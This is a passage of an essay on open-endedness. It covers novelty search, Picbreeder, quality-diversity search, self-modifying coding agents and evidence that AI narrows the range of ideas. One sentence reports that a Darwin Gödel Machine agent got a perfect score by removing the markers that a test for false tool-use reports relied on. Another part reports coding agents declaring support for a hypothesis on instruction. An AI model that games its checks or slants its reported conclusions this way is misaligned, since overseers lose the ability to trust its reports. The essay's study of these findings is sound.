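| 3 | 8 | 0.02 | 28.14 | 42.47 | 7.42 |
| 4 | 16 | 0.38 | 9.65 | 11.54 | 1.05 |
| 5 | 32 | 3.41 | 8.64 | 10.43 | 2.76 |
| 6 | 64 | 0.03 | 5.82 | 0.27 | 0.0052 |
| 7 | 128 | 1.06 | 5.34 | 0.70 | 0.00047 |

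All three versions produced some open-ended runs, so open-endedness doesn't strictly require dependence on the organism's own state. Adams and colleagues favour the state-dependent version because only it kept producing open-ended runs as organisms grew. With eight cells, they found none in the other two. An externally driven organism can't outlast its environment's cycle for long, and using a larger environment would require a new way of reading it. A state-dependent organism can use an environment of any size, and the same environment can change the organism's rule in different ways, depending on the organism's current state and rule.

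The scaling result is suggestive, but it comes from organisms of at most seven cells, and "unbounded" here means only that the organism runs longer before repeating than it could alone. A seven-cell organism, its changeable rule and a 14-cell environment together have 2<sup>7</sup> × 2<sup>8</sup> × 2<sup>14</sup>, or about 537 million, possible states. The whole system must therefore still repeat within about 537 million steps, compared with 128 for the organism alone.

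Avoiding repetition is also a weak test of creativity. In *PEPA*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) apply the definition to a four-legged robot that sets its own goals in an office building. They argue that the robot would be open-ended if it generated an endless series of distinct goals and never repeated a path. A robot could do that by wandering along slightly different routes forever.

### What undecidability can and cannot show

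Infinite systems escape the recurrence limit but face a different one. A problem is undecidable if no algorithm can answer it correctly in every case. The standard example is whether an arbitrary computer program will ever stop. *Undecidability and Irreducibility Conditions for Open Ended Evolution and Emergence* (Hernández-Orozco, Hernández-Quiroz and Zenil, 2016) proves that a strong form of open-endedness requires undecidability, under the following assumptions.

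1. The system is deterministic and computable, has infinitely many possible states and never cycles.
2. It is adapted at infinitely many times. "Adapted" means that a short program could work out the environment from the system's state.
3. Its complexity keeps reaching new heights without large drops.
4. Complexity means one of three measures that give random strings a low score. One of them, sophistication, counts only the part of a short description that captures structure and ignores the random part.

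The proof works by contradiction. Suppose an algorithm could list, in order, every time at which the system is adapted. That algorithm, the rules of the system and its environment, and the number *i* would then be enough to describe the *i*th adapted state. The algorithm and the rules have a fixed length, so any growth in the description must come from *i*. But infinitely many numbers have digits with no pattern, and patternless digits count as noise. The complexity of the adapted states would therefore keep falling back to a level that grows no faster than log log *i*. Even when *i* is 2<sup>300</sup>, log<sub>2</sub> log<sub>2</sub> *i* is only about 8. Such slow growth contradicts the third assumption, so the algorithm can't exist. Hernández-Orozco and colleagues also show that any algorithm could identify only a finite number of the adapted times.

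An observer could still run such a system and watch each state appear, but could not have a general method for telling which states are adapted.

The theorem shows that a computable system needs undecidability for this kind of open-endedness, but undecidability doesn't guarantee it. Tierra, for example, stalled even though some questions about its programs would be undecidable if it had unlimited memory. Hernández-Orozco and colleagues only conjecture that the result holds for other suitable complexity measures. They also don't present a computable system that is open-ended in this sense. Their example of a strongly open-ended system is uncomputable, because running it would require solving the halting problem.

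The December 2025 study of random Boolean networks looks for related behaviour in finite systems. A Boolean network is a set of on-off nodes, each of which updates according to the states of a few others. The researchers generated 1,000 networks of 100 nodes for each level of connectivity and ran them for a million steps. They scored each run by

Ω = (1/*T*<sup>2</sup>) Σ *d*<sub>j</sub>*k*<sub>j</sub>

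where *T* is the number of steps, *k*<sub>j</sub> is the length of the *j*th cycle that the network enters and *d*<sub>j</sub> is the time it spends there. An ordinary network soon settles into one cycle. If that cycle has 10 states and lasts for the whole run, Ω is only 0.00001. A high score requires long cycles and, in practice, rules that let the network leave one cycle for another.

Ordinary networks scored near zero, as expected. In sparsely connected networks with uniform wiring and simultaneous updates, occasionally switching between rule sets scored highest. In densely connected ones, the highest score went to a form of logic in which some outputs depend on whether a condition is possible or necessary in the current context. Flipping outputs at random scored poorly. Switching rule sets lost its advantage when the wiring was uneven and the update order was random.

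*Characterizing Open-Ended Evolution Through Undecidability Mechanisms in Random Boolean Networks* relates these methods to undecidability, but the connection is loose. The theorem assumes a deterministic system with infinitely many states, whereas these networks have finitely many and every successful method introduced randomness. The experiment is better evidence that structured rule changes keep a system moving between patterns. The researchers say that Ω is not a complete test of open-endedness, because it covers a limited time and they fixed the nodes and possible states in advance.

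### Reaching new forms and keeping them

The recurrence limit rarely matters in practice because the number of possible states grows so fast with a system's size. There are 2<sup>300</sup>, or about 2 × 10<sup>90</sup>, binary genomes of length 300. A computer that examined 10<sup>18</sup> per second would need about 5 × 10<sup>54</sup> times the present age of the universe to finish. A deterministic system usually repeats well before visiting every state. But even if each state led to a randomly chosen one, a system with 2<sup>300</sup> states would typically take about 10<sup>45</sup> steps to repeat.

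Evolution can use only the forms it can reach. A binary genome of length 300 has 300 neighbours one mutation away and 44,850 two mutations away. If none of these 45,150 genomes survives well enough to spread, a population that rarely produces three mutations at once is stuck, despite the 10<sup>90</sup> possibilities elsewhere. One LTEE population may be in a similar position. It had the lowest fitness of the nine that Lenski and colleagues tested, so it should have had the most room to improve, but it gained the least after generation 40,000. They suspect, but have not shown, that disruptive mutations moved it to a region with fewer useful changes nearby.

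Improvements also have to spread once they arise. A new mutation that improves fitness by 1% has only about a 2% chance of spreading through a large population, because most new mutants die out by accident while they are rare. When an advantage is smaller than about one divided by the population size, or 0.01% in a population of 10,000, chance largely determines whether the mutation spreads. Since improvements tend to shrink as organisms become better adapted, a small population in a constant environment can stop improving while better designs still exist. The LTEE cultures contain millions of cells even just after a transfer, which helps them keep smaller gains.

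The set of reachable forms can grow, however. Packard and colleagues report that Steen Rasmussen and Paolo Sibani distinguish optimisation, which searches a fixed space, from expansion, which enlarges it. They also describe Howard Pattee and Hiroki Sayama's argument that open-endedness is itself a product of evolution. On this view, early life may have been much less open-ended than life is now, and organisms later evolved mechanisms that widened what could come next. Language is an example, because it lets people combine and pass on ideas without waiting for genetic change.

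If Pattee and Sayama are right, designers don't have to build full open-endedness into a world at the start. But they would have to give the world some way to evolve the mechanisms that make it open-ended, and artificial worlds with fixed genomes and fixed actions may not allow this. Evolution can also lose these mechanisms, so a world that has been open-ended would not necessarily stay so.

### Endless, or unexhausted while resources last

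An endless process would keep producing new kinds of things forever. A closed, finite world can't do this, even with randomness, because a finite set of states contains only a finite number of distinct things. An endless process would need a world that can grow without limit, and nobody knows whether that is physically possible.

A process is unexhausted if it is still producing new kinds of things when its resources run out. This is a much easier condition to meet. The Sun will emit roughly 6 × 10<sup>43</sup> joules over the next five billion years. At room temperature, erasing one bit takes at least 3 × 10<sup>-21</sup> joules, so that energy is enough for at most about 2 × 10<sup>64</sup> erasures. A conventional computer that erased just one bit per genome would run out of energy after examining about one in 10<sup>26</sup> of the possible binary genomes of length 300.

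For a finite future, the sense that matters is being unexhausted, which depends on how fast novelty appears as well as on whether it has a ceiling. The LTEE's power law has no ceiling, and no one has found one for the complexity of agents in Geb, which rises with the logarithm of the world's size. Yet both kinds of growth could become too slow to matter long before the energy runs out. A process with a very high ceiling could produce more new kinds of things in the time available than one that has no ceiling but slows down early.

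## Does searching for a fixed goal reduce novelty?

How fast a process produces new kinds of things depends partly on what it rewards. An optimiser chooses actions by how well they score against a goal, so it favours whatever looks like progress towards that goal. Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley, who work on evolutionary algorithms, argue that this makes ambitious goals harder to reach and discards discoveries that would have led elsewhere.

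### Why stepping stones mislead an optimiser

A stepping stone is an intermediate result that makes a later discovery reachable, often without resembling it. Humans descend from flatworms, but picking the most human-looking flatworm in each generation would be a poor way to breed a human. Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives*, call a problem deceptive if always choosing what scores closest to the goal leads to a dead end. A finger trap is a simple example. Pulling your fingers apart seems like progress, but it tightens the woven tube around them, and you have to push them together first to get free.

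The early stepping stones to a more ambitious goal are less likely to resemble it, so measuring closeness to the goal helps less. Lehman and Stanley conclude that a single fixed goal stops innovation, because the search either gets stuck, if the goal is deceptive, or reaches the goal and has nothing left to do.

One argument that fixed goals reduce novelty is that natural evolution, mathematics, art and technology have no overall goal. This is weak evidence, because the people who produce mathematics and technology have many goals of their own. The Avida experiments provide more direct evidence, since the hardest task evolved only when simpler tasks were also rewarded. But those simpler tasks were goals too, so the experiments are evidence against relying on one distant goal, not against goals in general.

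### Novelty search in mazes

Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, tested the argument on simulated robots in a maze. An evolving neural network steered each robot. In the goal-directed version, a robot scored higher the closer it finished to the exit. In the other version, called novelty search, the exit played no part in the score. A robot scored higher the further it finished from where other robots had finished:

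ρ(x) = (1/k) Σ dist(x, μ<sub>i</sub>)

Here x is the robot's final position and μ<sub>1</sub> to μ<sub>k</sub> are the k nearest final positions among the current population and an archive of earlier robots. In the maze, dist is the square of the distance between two positions. If k is 2, a robot that stops 1 and 3 units from its two nearest neighbours scores (1 + 9)/2 = 5, while one that stops 10 and 14 units away scores (100 + 196)/2 = 148. A third version selected robots at random. The table shows how many runs produced a robot that reached the exit.

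| Maze | Novelty search | Goal-directed search | Random selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 | 21 of 40 |
| Hard | 39 of 40 | 3 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Hard, with two outer walls removed | 5 of 100 | 2 of 100 | not run |

In the hard maze, robots had to move away from the exit before they could reach it. Under goal-directed search, robots got stuck in the dead ends nearest the exit, and the search did no better than chance. Even in the medium maze, goal-directed search took about three times as many trials as novelty search.

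Lehman and Stanley designed the hard maze to be deceptive, so its result can't show how common deception is. *Surprise Search for Evolutionary Divergence* (2017) tested both methods on many computer-generated mazes, and novelty search beat goal-directed search in 40% of them. The success of goal-directed search also depends strongly on a maze's difficulty. In *Emergence of Novelty in Evolutionary Algorithms* (2022), it solved the easiest of three mazes in all 50 runs and never solved the other two.

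Novelty search fails when trivial differences are easy to produce, as in Hintze's model of ever-longer walks. In Lehman and Stanley's enclosed maze, a robot had to navigate to keep doing something new. With two outer walls removed, it could always end up somewhere new by driving off in a slightly different direction, so it didn't need to learn to navigate. Novelty search can still work in a large space of possible behaviors. It solved the enclosed maze even when Lehman and Stanley described each robot by 200 points along its path instead of one.

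Novelty search also struggles to reach a particular distant target. Lehman and Stanley tested it against other methods on 360 random mazes. It solved the most, but every method did worse as the route to the exit got longer. For most mazes with a shortest route of more than 80 squares, no method worked reliably.

Lehman and Stanley reject the objection that novelty is just another goal, because a goal specifies a region of the search space in advance, whereas what counts as novel changes with every discovery. The distinction is real, but someone still has to decide which differences count as novel. Measuring the final position worked well partly because the experimenters knew that location mattered.

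### Picbreeder

Picbreeder, a website that opened in August 2007, let people breed pictures. A small neural network drew each picture by calculating the brightness of every point from its position. Visitors chose the pictures they liked, the site produced mutated offspring, and visitors repeated the process until they published a result. Anyone could then continue from a published picture, using a feature called branching.

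By August 2010 the Picbreeder site held more than 7,500 pictures, including recognisable faces, animals and landscapes. Secretan, Beato and colleagues (2011) report in *Picbreeder* that 88.1% of them branched from another picture. A published picture had typically gone through 151 generations, about 20 of them in its last user's session. Top-rated pictures had about four times as many top-rated children as the average picture, so ratings helped identify promising parents. But most top-rated pictures had parents that were not top-rated, and a site that kept only top-rated pictures would have lost those lines of descent.

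The best-known Picbreeder picture is a skull that emerged after 74 generations, from ancestors that looked like a crescent, a doughnut and a dish. Woolley and Stanley (2011), in *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation*, tested whether evolution could produce it again when it was set as a target. They used six Picbreeder pictures as targets and ran the same evolutionary software, but selected pictures by a similarity score instead of having users choose them. They ran the software 20 times for each target, for up to 30,000 generations per run, with ten times Picbreeder's population.

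| Target | Generations on Picbreeder | Successful runs out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Simple pattern | 1 | 14 |
| Crescent | 12 | 11 |
| Eye | 12 | 1 |
| Warp | 5 | 0 |
| Butterfly | 90 | 0 |
| Skull | 74 | 0 |

The comparison is less fair than it looks, because Picbreeder's users were free to like anything that turned up, while the software had to match one particular picture. If the site started again from scratch, it would almost certainly never produce the same skull. Woolley and Stanley accept that the skull appeared only once, and suggest judging a search by whether it keeps producing interesting things. That is a sensible test for open-endedness, but it supports only the narrower claim that a search without a fixed target is good at finding something worthwhile, rather than a specific thing. The users also had a human ability to spot faces and animals, which the similarity scores lacked.

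In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) reproduced the Picbreeder skull exactly with a better optimiser, gradient descent, which is the standard way of training neural networks. But inside, the trained network split what should be single features into disconnected pieces and mixed together features that should be separate. Small changes to it tend to spoil the picture, whereas parts of the Picbreeder network often correspond to recognisable features, so small changes there tend to give meaningful variations, such as a mouth opening.

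Two systems with the same output can therefore differ in how much novelty they can lead to. This evidence comes from toy networks that each draw one picture. The fixed goal may not be the only cause of the difference, because the Picbreeder networks also grew during evolution while the trained ones had a fixed structure. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (2026) replaced Picbreeder's users with AI models and found an intermediate degree of organisation in a skull bred this way.

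### Keeping many kinds of solution

Researchers then looked for ways to pursue quality without losing stepping stones. Quality-diversity search keeps the best solution found in each of many categories instead of a single best solution overall. Suppose a designer sorts walking robots by how much they use each leg. A robot that limps on its left leg competes only with others that limp the same way, so a faster robot with an even gait can't displace it. Mutating the limping robot might later produce a good gait in another category.

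In the best-known application, Antoine Cully, Jeff Clune and colleagues used an algorithm called MAP-Elites to build a large collection of gaits, which a damaged robot could search for one that still worked. In an essay for O'Reilly, Stanley, Lehman and Lisa Soros describe this as a practical success but say that both novelty search and quality-diversity search stop producing anything interesting within days, because there are only so many ways to walk.

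More recent systems, such as the *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025), apply the same idea to computer programs. Its model is the Gödel machine, a theoretical program proposed by Jürgen Schmidhuber that rewrites itself whenever it can prove that the change is an improvement. The 2025 system replaces proof with testing. It starts with one coding agent, an AI system that writes and edits software, and has it modify its own code. A new version joins an archive if it runs and can still edit code, and any archived version may become a parent later. This entry rule is a minimal criterion like the one in Chromaria, since it excludes versions that can't continue the process but doesn't require new versions to be better than their parents.

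The developers also tested the system with each of its two main parts removed in turn. One test removed the archive, so the system could not return to older versions. The other kept the agent that wrote the modifications fixed, so improvements in coding skill could not feed back into the search. The complete system did better than either. *Hyperagents* (2026) includes the same two comparisons for a successor whose agents can also rewrite the procedure that generates improvements.

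Another successor, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, applies the stepping-stone idea to the choice of parents. According to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), it guides the search with a measure based on clades, each made up of an ancestor and all its descendants. An agent with a mediocre score can therefore be valuable for its descendants.

These systems use variety to score better on coding tests that people chose. They are good evidence that an optimiser can benefit from an archive, but only weak evidence that it would keep producing new kinds of things once it had mastered the tests.

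### Searching a space and enlarging it

Rasmussen and Sibani distinguish optimisation, which searches a fixed space, from expansion, which enlarges it. This distinction helps explain why the methods above eventually stop producing novelty. Packard and colleagues compare it with the choice in machine learning between exploitation, which uses what a system has already learned, and exploration, which tries something else. But exploration in machine learning still searches a space of fixed size, so even a system that explores constantly may never expand that space.

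Novelty search in the enclosed maze is pure exploration. The neural networks could grow, but a robot's behaviour was recorded only as the place where it stopped on the same floor, so the search ran out of new behaviour once robots had stopped everywhere. Removing the walls made the floor larger but added nothing interesting to do on it. Useful expansion therefore has to add opportunities as well as room.

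One way to add opportunities is to let the problems evolve, as POET did with obstacle courses. Jonathan Brant and Stanley evolved mazes together with the robots that solve them. Each maze has to be solvable by some robot and each robot has to solve some maze, and both become more complex over time. In their O'Reilly essay, Stanley and colleagues imagine running this for a billion years and finding mazes the size of the solar system. They doubt that this would be open-ended in the fullest sense, since it would still produce only mazes and robots that solve them.

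Searching for a fixed goal can still create new possibilities. Someone who wants to cross an ocean may invent the ship, and ships make overseas trade, piracy and naval war possible. But an optimiser has a reason to pursue those possibilities only if they help it reach its original goal.

### A great discovery from one stated problem

The strongest evidence against Lehman and Stanley comes from mathematics. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and a famous open problem was whether a smooth flow can develop a singularity, a point where the solution breaks down. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced that its AI agents had proved that this can happen in finite time when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid.

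*Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) describes the search, in which about 10,000 agents ran at the same time, tried different formulations of the problem, shared their intermediate findings and built on the promising ones. They found the solution in about 88 hours, then spent 17 more writing it in a form that the proof checker Lean could verify.

Few fixed goals are more ambitious than this one, so ambition alone doesn't make a goal unreachable. The result fits better with a narrower version of Lehman and Stanley's argument, that resemblance to the goal is a bad guide. An agent that knows a lot of mathematics can recognise a useful partial result even if it looks nothing like a finished proof, while a robot guided by a distance score has no comparable way to recognise useful steps. The agents also pursued many approaches at once, which protects a search against dead ends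 much as an archive does.

The example provides less evidence about where goals come from. Mathematicians had posed the problem and built the theory around it over many decades, mostly while working on other questions. A search for one proof also ends when it succeeds. Nobody ran a comparison in which 10,000 agents chose their own problems, so we can't tell whether that would have produced more or less new mathematics.

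### When growth requires a mixture

Lo and Zhao also present a mathematical model in which maximising a fixed quantity preserves variety. In each generation, every member of a large population chooses action *a* or action *b*. The environment then takes one of two states, which is the same for everyone. Members whose action suits that state have *m* offspring each, and the others have none.

Let *p* be the probability that *a* succeeds and *f* the share of members that choose it. The population is multiplied by *mf* if *a* succeeds and by *m*(1 − *f*) if *b* does. Growth compounds, so the quantity that matters in the long run is the average logarithm of these factors:

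I(f) = log *m* + *p* log *f* + (1 − *p*) log(1 − *f*)

This is largest when *f* = *p*. If *a* succeeds 70% of the time, the fastest-growing population has 70% of its members choosing *a* and 30% choosing *b*. The growth lost by any other mixture is

R(f) = *p* log(*p*/*f*) + (1 − *p*) log((1 − *p*)/(1 − *f*))

For a population in which 90% choose *a*, this comes to 0.7 ln(0.7/0.9) + 0.3 ln(0.3/0.1), or about 0.154 per generation. If successful members have two offspring each, the 70% population typically grows by about 9% per generation, while the 90% population shrinks by about 7%.

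A population in which everyone chooses *a* dies out the first time *b* succeeds. Its chance of lasting 20 generations is 0.7<sup>20</sup>, or less than one in a thousand. Yet this strategy has the highest *average* number of offspring, 0.7*m* per member, compared with 0.58*m* for the 70% mixture, because the population becomes enormous in a few lucky histories. An optimiser would therefore discard variety if it maximised the average, but keep it if it maximised long-run growth.

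The result depends on all members of the population sharing the same luck. If each member instead had an independent 70% chance of succeeding with *a*, about 70% of those choosing *a* in a large population would succeed in every generation, and the best policy would be for everyone to choose *a*.

The variety that survives in this model is also limited. All members can inherit the same behaviour, such as choosing *a* with probability 0.7, and still act differently. Both actions exist from the start and the model has no mutation, so nothing new can arise. The model explains why an optimiser might maintain diversity, which may help produce novelty but isn't novelty itself.

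### More search towards the wrong target

Lo and Zhao then let an agent direct its own evolution. After the odds change, the agent generates several variants of its current behaviour, and an evaluator picks the one closest to a target. The agent learns from that variant and passes on the result. In their main example, a population takes about 145 generations to reduce the loss in growth by 99% through natural selection alone. It takes 22 if members can also inherit what others learned, and about 6 if the agent generates one variant per generation. With ten variants, it takes about 4.

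If the evaluator has the wrong target, the same process moves the agent to the wrong place just as fast, and generating more variants only gets it there sooner. Suppose the true odds are 0.7, the evaluator's target is 0.9 and the agent starts at 0.5. The agent's loss is 0.082 at the start, would be zero at 0.7, and rises to 0.154 at 0.9. The agent improves the whole way by the evaluator's measure, but its loss nearly doubles.

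Similarly, the Darwin Gödel Machine tested whether agents falsely reported using a tool, and one agent earned a perfect score by removing the markers that the test relied on.

In the model, natural selection can correct the error if some members have kept the right behaviour, because they reproduce faster. How long this takes depends on how wrong the target is. Their advantage is 0.154 per generation with a target of 0.9 but only about 0.001 with a target of 0.72, so the correction takes roughly 150 times as long in the second case. If the population has already discarded every member with the right behaviour, selection cannot correct the error.

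The model assumes that every variant moves towards the target, so it has no dead ends. It therefore leaves out deception, which Lehman and Stanley consider the most important problem. In their mazes, the goal is correct, but heading towards it can lead to a dead end. Lo and Zhao's agent has a clear path, but its goal is incorrect. A real optimiser could face both problems.

### When an optimiser keeps variety

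An optimiser has reason to keep variety when it doesn't know which path leads to its goal, or when a shared shock could wipe out a uniform population. Both reasons weaken as it learns more. If the agents in Lo and Zhao's model could predict each state of the environment, they would do best without any mixture of behaviours. Once a search has found a proof or the fastest gait, the alternatives are useful only if the optimiser expects another problem.

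An agent with unlimited resources adapts fastest by generating as many variants as it can. An agent trying to minimise its use of resources should stop when another variant would use more than it saves. In Lo and Zhao's formula, suppose that learning alone closes 10% of the gap to the target per generation, and that each variant uses a tenth of the resources of a round of learning. Total resource use is then lowest with six variants if a single variant can close the whole gap, but with three if it can close at most half.

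An optimiser that limits its use of resources therefore explores less in this model when the problem is harder, because each attempt achieves less with the same resources. Lehman and Stanley's argument implies that it should explore more, since hard problems are the most likely to need strange intermediate steps. An optimiser that judged attempts only by their immediate progress would explore less where those steps were hardest to recognise.

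## Do present AI systems widen or narrow the range of ideas?

Many people already use language models to write, design and do research, so researchers can measure the effect on variety directly. The effect can differ between one person and a population. Suppose 100 people each name a café and come up with 80 different names without help, many of them poor. If they all ask a chatbot instead, every name may improve while the number of different names falls to 20. Homogenisation is a fall in the variety of outputs or ideas across a population, even if individual items improve. It could slow later discoveries, because any of the missing ideas might have been a stepping stone to them.

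### Similar answers from different models

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, collected about 26,000 real chatbot queries that have many good answers, such as requests for a motto or a metaphor. They put 100 of these queries to more than 70 language models, 50 times each. They then used an embedding model, which turns text into a list of numbers, to measure how similar the answers were. Unrelated texts score near 0 and identical texts score 1.

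When one model answered the same query 50 times, the average similarity of its answers was above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Answers from different models were nearly as similar, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82 depending on the pair. The 50 most similar answers to a query typically came from about eight of the 25 models studied in detail. Two models from the same developer wrote identical mottos for a page about wealth and self-help.

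As a baseline, Jiang and colleagues used pairs of answers to different queries, which have a similarity of 0.1 to 0.2. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that any two answers to the same query will look alike by that standard, because they share a topic and a format. Their baseline was pairs that answer the same query with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs typically scored about 0.7, and between 20% and 32% of them scored above 0.8. In the original study, 61% of the models' same-query pairs scored above 0.8, even with a sampling method meant to increase variety. That is two to three times the rate for the new baseline, but more than a thousand times the rate for the original one.

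The best-known example in *Artificial Hivemind* asks models for a metaphor about time. Their answers seemed to form two groups, time as a river and time as a weaver. Schaeffer and colleagues had a language model label the answers from 43 of the original models. The river appeared in 90% of the answers and weaving in only 3%, so they were even more concentrated than the two groups suggest. But time was also one of the least varied of the 12 topics Schaeffer and colleagues tried, and people have compared it to a river since antiquity.

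Neither study shows whether people would have been more original, because neither has a human comparison. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small online pilot to collect one, but didn't use the data because they suspected that AI had written most of the submissions.

### Are models less varied than people?

Azad and Baten (2026), in *Ex Ante Evaluation of AI-Induced Idea Diversity Collapse*, do have human comparisons. Their method estimates how much a model would crowd people's ideas together before anyone releases it. It needs only a set of answers from people working without AI and a set from the model, both to the same task. Let κ<sub>H</sub> be the average similarity between two people's answers and κ<sub>A</sub> the average similarity between two of the model's answers, both on a scale from 0 to 1. Excess crowding is

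Δ = κ<sub>A</sub> − κ<sub>H</sub>, or zero if this is negative,

and the diversity ratio is

ρ = (1 − κ<sub>A</sub>)/(1 − κ<sub>H</sub>).

A ratio of 1 or more means the model's answers are at least as varied as people's. For smartphone slogans, the published results for GPT-5.4 imply an average similarity of about 0.60 between two people's slogans and about 0.93 between two of the model's slogans. Excess crowding was therefore 0.33 and the ratio was 0.18, so by this measure the model's slogans were less than a fifth as varied as people's.

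Azad and Baten tested three models on slogans, short stories and unusual uses for common objects. The ratio was clearly below 1 in all nine combinations of model and task. It was also below 1 when they compared only the plots of the stories or the words of the slogans.

The size of the gap depends heavily on the measure. For unusual uses, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a ratio of 0.31 when similarity was measured with an embedding model, but 0.72 when two answers counted as similar only if they proposed the same use. On the second measure, the other two models scored 0.87 and 0.94. Much of the crowding in this task may therefore come from similar wording. But when matches are rare, the ratio can be near 1 despite a large difference in how often they occur. If two people proposed the same use 2% of the time and two runs of a model did so 15% of the time, the ratio would still be 0.87.

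Asking one model 50 times is a reasonable comparison if many people rely on that model, although one person asked 50 times would repeat ideas too. A study by Emily Wenger and Yoed Kenett is more relevant to a world with many models. Dolan (2026) reports in *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform* that they gave the same verbal creativity tests to 22 chatbots and 102 people. Individual chatbots did about as well as the average person or slightly better, but the chatbots' answers were significantly more alike than the people's.

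### What happens when people use AI

People can edit or ignore what a model suggests, so the variety of their finished work may fall less than the variety of the suggestions. *Does generative AI make us think alike?* (De Rooij and Biskjaer, 2026) combined 61 estimates of the effect from 19 studies that compared people working with and without AI. On average, AI made different people's work more alike, and publication bias did not explain the result.

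The conference version, *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous* (2026), reports an effect of *d* = 0.334, or about a third of a standard deviation. If similarity scores follow a bell curve in both groups, a randomly chosen score from the AI group would exceed one from the other group about 59% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect. The effect is small and much less dramatic than the slogan result suggests.

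The effect was strongest when people had to generate ideas for a defined problem, such as improving public transport. It was weaker in very open tasks, such as listing uses for a paperclip. De Rooij and Biskjaer also found a small effect outside the laboratory when comparing essays and artworks from before and after AI tools became common. They found signs, too, that people's ideas stayed more alike after they stopped using AI. Both findings rest on few studies. Most of the evidence concerns text, so it may not apply to other media, such as music.

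De Rooij and Biskjaer argue that a small effect could matter because so many people use similar systems. That is plausible, but more users would not by themselves make the average effect larger, because an experiment that gives everyone in one group the same tool already imitates a society in which everyone uses it. An opinion paper from the University of Southern California, summarised in Grimmett's *AI may be making us think and write more alike*, warns that unchecked homogenisation could reduce humanity's collective wisdom and ability to adapt. A small average effect, measured mostly in short tasks, can't establish that.

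### Why ideas converge

One likely cause is that developers train language models to predict text from overlapping collections. If most writers compare time to a river, every model learns that this is a likely comparison. The way models produce text can then exaggerate the pattern. In the main *Artificial Hivemind* tests, the models chose each word only from the most likely options that together made up 90% of the probability, excluding the least likely words.

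After this first stage, developers usually train a model further on human preferences. A second model, called a reward model, learns to predict which answers people like, and the language model learns to produce answers that score well. Jiang and colleagues collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 answers. Reward models agreed less well with people when they had to judge answers that people considered about equally good. A reward model may therefore favour one of two equally good answers, and training can turn a slight preference into a large one. In the standard formula, training multiplies an answer's original probability by

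exp(*r*/β),

where *r* is its reward and β sets how strongly the model must stick to its original behaviour. Suppose two answers start out equally likely, one scores 0.2 higher and β is 0.1. The favoured answer becomes e<sup>2</sup>, or about 7.4, times as likely as the other, so it appears 88% of the time. If reward models tend to favour typical answers, this makes typical answers dominate. The ratings study shows that the reward models are unreliable in such cases, but not how much of the repetition they cause.

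Concentration among users adds to the problem. If five models are equally popular, two random people use the same one 20% of the time. If one model has 60% of users and four others have 10% each, they do so 40% of the time. Azad and Baten express the cost to a user as a share of the value of being distinctive:

1 − exp(−XΔ),

where X is the number of other people using the same model for the same task. For GPT-5.4's slogans, the cost is 28% with one other user and 96% with ten. These percentages are rough at best, because the formula treats a difference in average similarity as if it were the chance that two ideas collide. The direction is sensible, though, and the similarity between models means that spreading users across more of them would help only partly.

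The loss could accumulate if developers train new models on the output of older ones. Suppose an idea appears in one of every thousand answers, and developers train the next model only on a random sample of a thousand. There is a 37% chance that the sample contains no example of the idea for the model to learn from. Chance removes rare genes from small populations in a similar way. Keeping older human texts in the training data would protect the idea. Jiang and colleagues list AI-generated training data as one possible reason why different models give similar answers, but say the causes remain unclear because companies don't disclose how they train their models.

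### Coding agents that try many methods

The evidence on data analysis is more mixed. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) had two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, study whether immigration reduces public support for social policy. Seventy-three teams of human researchers had already studied this question with the same data. Each agent did the analysis 20 times without human help, from the research plan to the written conclusion.

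Each analysis involves many choices, such as which countries to include and which statistical model to fit. A sample of 20 human teams produced an average of 16 estimates per team, each from a different combination of choices. Codex produced 18 estimates per run, and Claude Code produced 53. None of the agents' combinations exactly matched a human team's. The agents also planned checks that no human team had named, such as repeating the analysis with each country left out in turn.

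Alizadeh and colleagues conclude that Codex matches the human teams' methodological diversity and Claude Code exceeds it. This is true of the number of estimates, but other results in the study are less favourable. The researchers measured how far any two analyses overlapped, on a scale from 0 (no shared choices) to 1 (identical choices). Two Codex analyses typically scored 0.70, compared with about 0.45 for two human analyses or two Claude Code analyses. The two agents also resembled each other more than either resembled people. Eastern European countries were included in 5% to 10% of the agents' runs, compared with 25% of the human teams' analyses.

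The agents could also search the web freely, so some of their variety may have come from published human work. The study is still good evidence that agents don't always settle on one standard method, at least when a task rewards thoroughness.

Varied methods didn't guarantee independent conclusions. When the researchers told the agents to select the results that best fitted the hypothesis, Claude Code's estimates barely changed, but the number of its runs that declared support rose from 2 to 18 out of 20. For Codex, the number rose only from 3 to 5. A population of such agents could try many methods and still report the conclusions its users wanted.

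### New results in mathematics

The clearest evidence that AI can be original comes from mathematics. In May 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...* (The Decoder, 2026) reports that nine outside mathematicians verified the proof. The AI model Fable then helped find a counterexample showing that the Jacobian conjecture is false in three or more dimensions. The conjecture said that a polynomial map passing a certain test always has an inverse that is also a polynomial map. Terence Tao (2026), in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, notes that the counterexample is extremely quick to check but that brute force would have been very unlikely to find it.

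Mathematicians had looked for these answers for decades without finding them, so neither result can be a copy of a typical answer. Both are at least innovations in the terms of Banzhaf and colleagues, because they change what mathematicians believe to be true.

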